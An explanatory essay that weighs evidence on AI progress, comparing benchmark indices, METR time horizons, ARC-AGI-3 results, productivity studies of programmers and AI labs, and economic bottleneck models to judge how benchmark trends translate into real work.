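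Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in its index's units. METR's time horizon is one example. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if a model with an index of 140 has a one-hour horizon, a model at 150 has a four-hour horizon and one at 160 has a 16-hour horizon. The second ten-point step adds four times as many hours as the first. This weakens claims about how much better one model is than another, but forecasters can still extrapolate a trend in the index that has been linear so far.

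### Whether progress sped up

The choice of benchmarks can also affect whether progress seems to accelerate. In April 2026, Epoch AI found a speed-up in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It fitted eight types of curve to each of these three measures and checked how well they predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, the steeper one for reasoning models, predicted them best. A fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

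Epoch suggests that WeirdML is unlike what companies have been training for, because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that agree are not independent, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Adding them to the index may have made the acceleration look larger than it would across a fixed range of abilities.

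According to Epoch AI's latest trend, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives about 168 by then, so the new model was five or six months ahead of the trend. However, scores for recent models are normally uncertain by a few points. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs from 159 to 166.

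### Ten scores instead of one

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological account of human intelligence, and gives each a maximum of 10 percentage points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
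|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029. But three abilities didn't improve in those 29 months. If they stayed where they were and the other seven reached the maximum, the total would stop at 77%. This is probably the clearest case of a single line misleading a forecaster, because the total can rise quickly for years without showing that some abilities aren't improving.

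Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information, and both models scored zero on every part of it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving it the same weight as the other abilities. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it retained nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Models partly make up for this weakness by searching outside documents or holding very long texts in context.

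*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also uses averages that give more weight to low scores. GPT-5's four working-memory scores were 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is only 1.9 (with a tiny number in place of the zero). That seems too low for jobs that never use the missing ability, and the ordinary average is too high for jobs that depend on it. The separate scores are more useful than either average, though these are for GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models.

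### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a more basic objection to scores like these. As Krakauer summarizes his 2019 argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet cares about how efficiently a system learns new skills. If one student needs ten lessons to score 90% on an exam and another needs a thousand, their scores are the same, but the first will probably do better in a subject new to both. A forecast based on skill scores could therefore be right about the tasks companies train for and badly wrong about unfamiliar ones.

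ARC-AGI-3 is the latest attempt to test this. ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, describes it as 135 new game-like environments, released in March 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a model has to explore each environment, work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real-world tasks make the same demands. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%, although both had improved on many other benchmarks.

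The gap closed within months. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

ECI scores gave almost no indication of this. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, a difference of about three points. If the slope were the same as on the original ARC-AGI, going from 0.43% to 30.2% would take about 22 ECI points.

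Some of the rise comes from the software around the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that the model beat Opus 5 when it could keep that reasoning, according to The Decoder, and argued that benchmarks always measure the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard setup. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Both arguments are reasonable, but someone forecasting what AI will do at work should probably care more about the higher-scoring setup, since employers can use it.

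These results make it hard to argue that the best models can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. But they don't refute Chollet's argument, because companies had eight months to train on similar games, and a perfect score could be another skill gained through training. Adapting within one game is also different from getting better over many attempts. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to.

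Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness contains a practical reply to Chollet. Inefficient learning may not hold AI back much if companies can afford to train models on nearly everything. Scores could then keep rising in every area without any deep general ability, as long as companies keep investing and suitable training data exists. Forecasts would be most likely to fail for work that leaves few records to train on, or that changes faster than companies can retrain their models.

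## From benchmark trends to real work

Some researchers have measured AI's effect on real work instead of using benchmarks. They have mostly studied programming, where AI is strongest and a benefit should be easiest to find.

### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each task, which mostly meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

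According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models now speed developers up instead of slowing them down, but the trial design has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held tasks back, because they expected AI to help a lot with that work. Leaving out those tasks makes the measured benefit too small. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer shows how much they get done in a day.

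Faster coding doesn't automatically produce more software, either. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan reported that downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and release it, and those steps apparently sped up much less.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

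OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how its own researchers use AI. The setting is about as favorable as one could find, because the users are experts on the technology. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful attempts. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents did.

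In a November sequel, subtitled "The jagged frontier," OpenAI looked at where the agents' performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates differed even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

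The improvement fits METR's trend surprisingly well. On METR's curve, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% takes about 1.75 doublings of the time horizon, and raising it from 13% to 35% takes about 2.1. Over seven months, that is a doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, compared with METR's 3.6. The match may be partly luck, since OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give agents to do. The level of the horizon, however, is much lower than METR's. These success rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while METR reported up to 27 hours for public models.

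### Naam's comparison

This difference in level is Naam's main argument against trend extrapolation. He converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared them with 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

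If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would only delay a forecast, by about a year and a half at METR's November pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizons did. The success rates from March to October suggest otherwise. Both findings could be right if agents improved quickly on tasks they used to fail and slowly on tasks they mostly got right.

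One of three objections Naam takes up in an addendum is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to start from. METR's direct measurements provide a check. A 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So the 33-fold gap doesn't depend much on the ECI, but the 133-fold gap probably does.

Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If one task in ten is impossible, a model must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, which more than halves its 80% horizon on METR's curve. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect model can't get above 80%. This could explain a good part of the gap at 80%, but it explains little of the gap at 50%, which is still about twelvefold.

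Anthropic may also be far ahead of the two companies that Naam studied. He has little data to test this because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. But a six-month lead would account for less than two doublings, or a factor of about three.

A simpler explanation may be that METR and OpenAI measure different people's time. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. Dividing 27 hours by that factor gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes the two-hour horizon at OpenAI. If OpenAI's time estimates describe people who know its code well, little gap may remain at the 50% success rate, which would support METR's trend line.

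### A test by occupation

Programming and AI research are a small part of the economy. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

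In GDPval, an expert in the same occupation compares a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model when GDPval came out, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A GDPval score of 83% doesn't mean a model could do 83% of these jobs. Each task comes with its instructions and files, and the model submits its answer once. In a real job, people spend a lot of time finding out what a client wants, and they revise their work when someone objects. The scoring also counts every loss equally, whether the model chose an ugly layout or invented a legal precedent. GDPval is still better evidence about office work than a mathematics benchmark, because its tasks and judges both come from the occupations it covers.

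### Why the slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI does nine hours of the work 1,000 times faster. Those nine hours shrink to about 32 seconds. The tenth hour doesn't change, so the whole job is only about ten times faster. Doing the same nine hours of work a million times faster would save only another half minute.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

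speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The results from Demirer and colleagues fit this formula if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) would then raise releases by 30%. This is only a rough illustration, since more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding.

Kwa applied similar reasoning to Anthropic, noting that the model is a personal view and that others at METR disagree with it. If work other than coding takes up half of people's time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their code output. By this logic, a 180% increase in code means either that coding used to take up well over half of developers' time or that much of the new code is never released.

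Amdahl's law assumes that a job always needs the same mix of tasks. Economists usually allow some substitution. For example, a research team short of computing power can spend more time choosing which experiments to run. A standard model combines research labor L and computing power K:

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. The table shows research effort as labor grows from 1 while computing power stays at 1.

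| Labor | No substitution (ρ → −∞) | Partial bottleneck (ρ = −1) | Cobb-Douglas (ρ → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |

With no substitution, extra labor achieves nothing. With a partial bottleneck, it helps at first but can at most double research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas model, research effort can grow without limit. The last two columns are close when labor has grown fourfold but far apart when it has grown a hundredfold, so a forecaster looking at early data could easily mistake one for the other.

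Users also can't see where an AI system is weak. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this problem with a bridge that alternates between safe two-meter spans and dangerous eight-meter ones. The average span is five meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans and so experiences an average of 6.8 meters. If a bigger model halves every span, the danger shrinks, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

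The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on a benchmark that counts every span once. A benchmark with tasks sampled the way users choose them would also give 6.8 meters. So Gans's example is about unrepresentative tests.

### Learning on the job, and getting it right every time

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the main thing AI lacks is continual learning. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that a new employee may be no better than a model on the first day but improves over months of feedback, while the model starts afresh each session. In December 2025, he added that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in specific skills, such as using a web browser, which would make little sense if models could soon learn on the job as people do. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

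If Patel is right, GDPval overstates how useful models are, because its one-off tasks leave out the improvement an employee would make with practice. Epoch AI's finding that models struggle to learn from repeated games supports him. But OpenAI's agents doubled their unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, in a workplace full of private code and local habits. Models can evidently take over a good deal of work without learning as people do, but it's less clear that they can take over a job whose value comes mostly from knowing the clients and colleagues.

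Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalize unreliably to situations unlike their training data. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to excitement about Anthropic's model Mythos. He accepts that it is very good at coding but calls 50% success a low bar and notes the lack of data at 95% or 99%. He also attributes much of the recent progress to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, and expects these methods to work best in areas like coding.

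METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much the time horizon shrinks when a task demands more reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 95% horizon of about 55 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes if the curve held at such high success rates, which nobody has shown.

The point about tools seems right, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence about progress in nursing, where no computer can check the work. But the point matters little for software, because employers can use the same tools.

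### The speed-up inside Anthropic

AI research should be a good place to see bottlenecks, because it depends on scarce computing power and human judgment about what to try. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

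The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which shows progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so people were still doing the hardest work during the speed-up.

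Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. In a Cobb-Douglas model where labor and experiment compute are equally important, the required increase in effective labor is the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra suggests about 10 times to account for the easiest ideas having run out, and Anthropic employees informally estimate 12.

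A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. EconoTimes reported that the median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of the team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the company is different, but the answer is hard to reconcile with a factor of 10.

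In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that a doubling rules out some economists' strong bottleneck views, which hold that extra labor makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and doubts that accelerating progress is inevitable.

How much METR's estimate rules out depends on the exact speed-up. Cotra's central assumptions imply that software accounts for half to two-thirds of progress. Under the partial bottleneck in the table, labor can at most double research effort, so overall progress would be at most 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. That ceiling rules out a doubling but allows a 1.4-fold speed-up. The estimate is therefore strong evidence against the column with no substitution, but much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two.

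Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck stood in the way of further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. METR is also uncertain how these scores relate to broader real-world ability. AI research suits AI unusually well because so much of it is code that a computer can run and test, so claims of a similar speed-up in law or nursing would need separate evidence.
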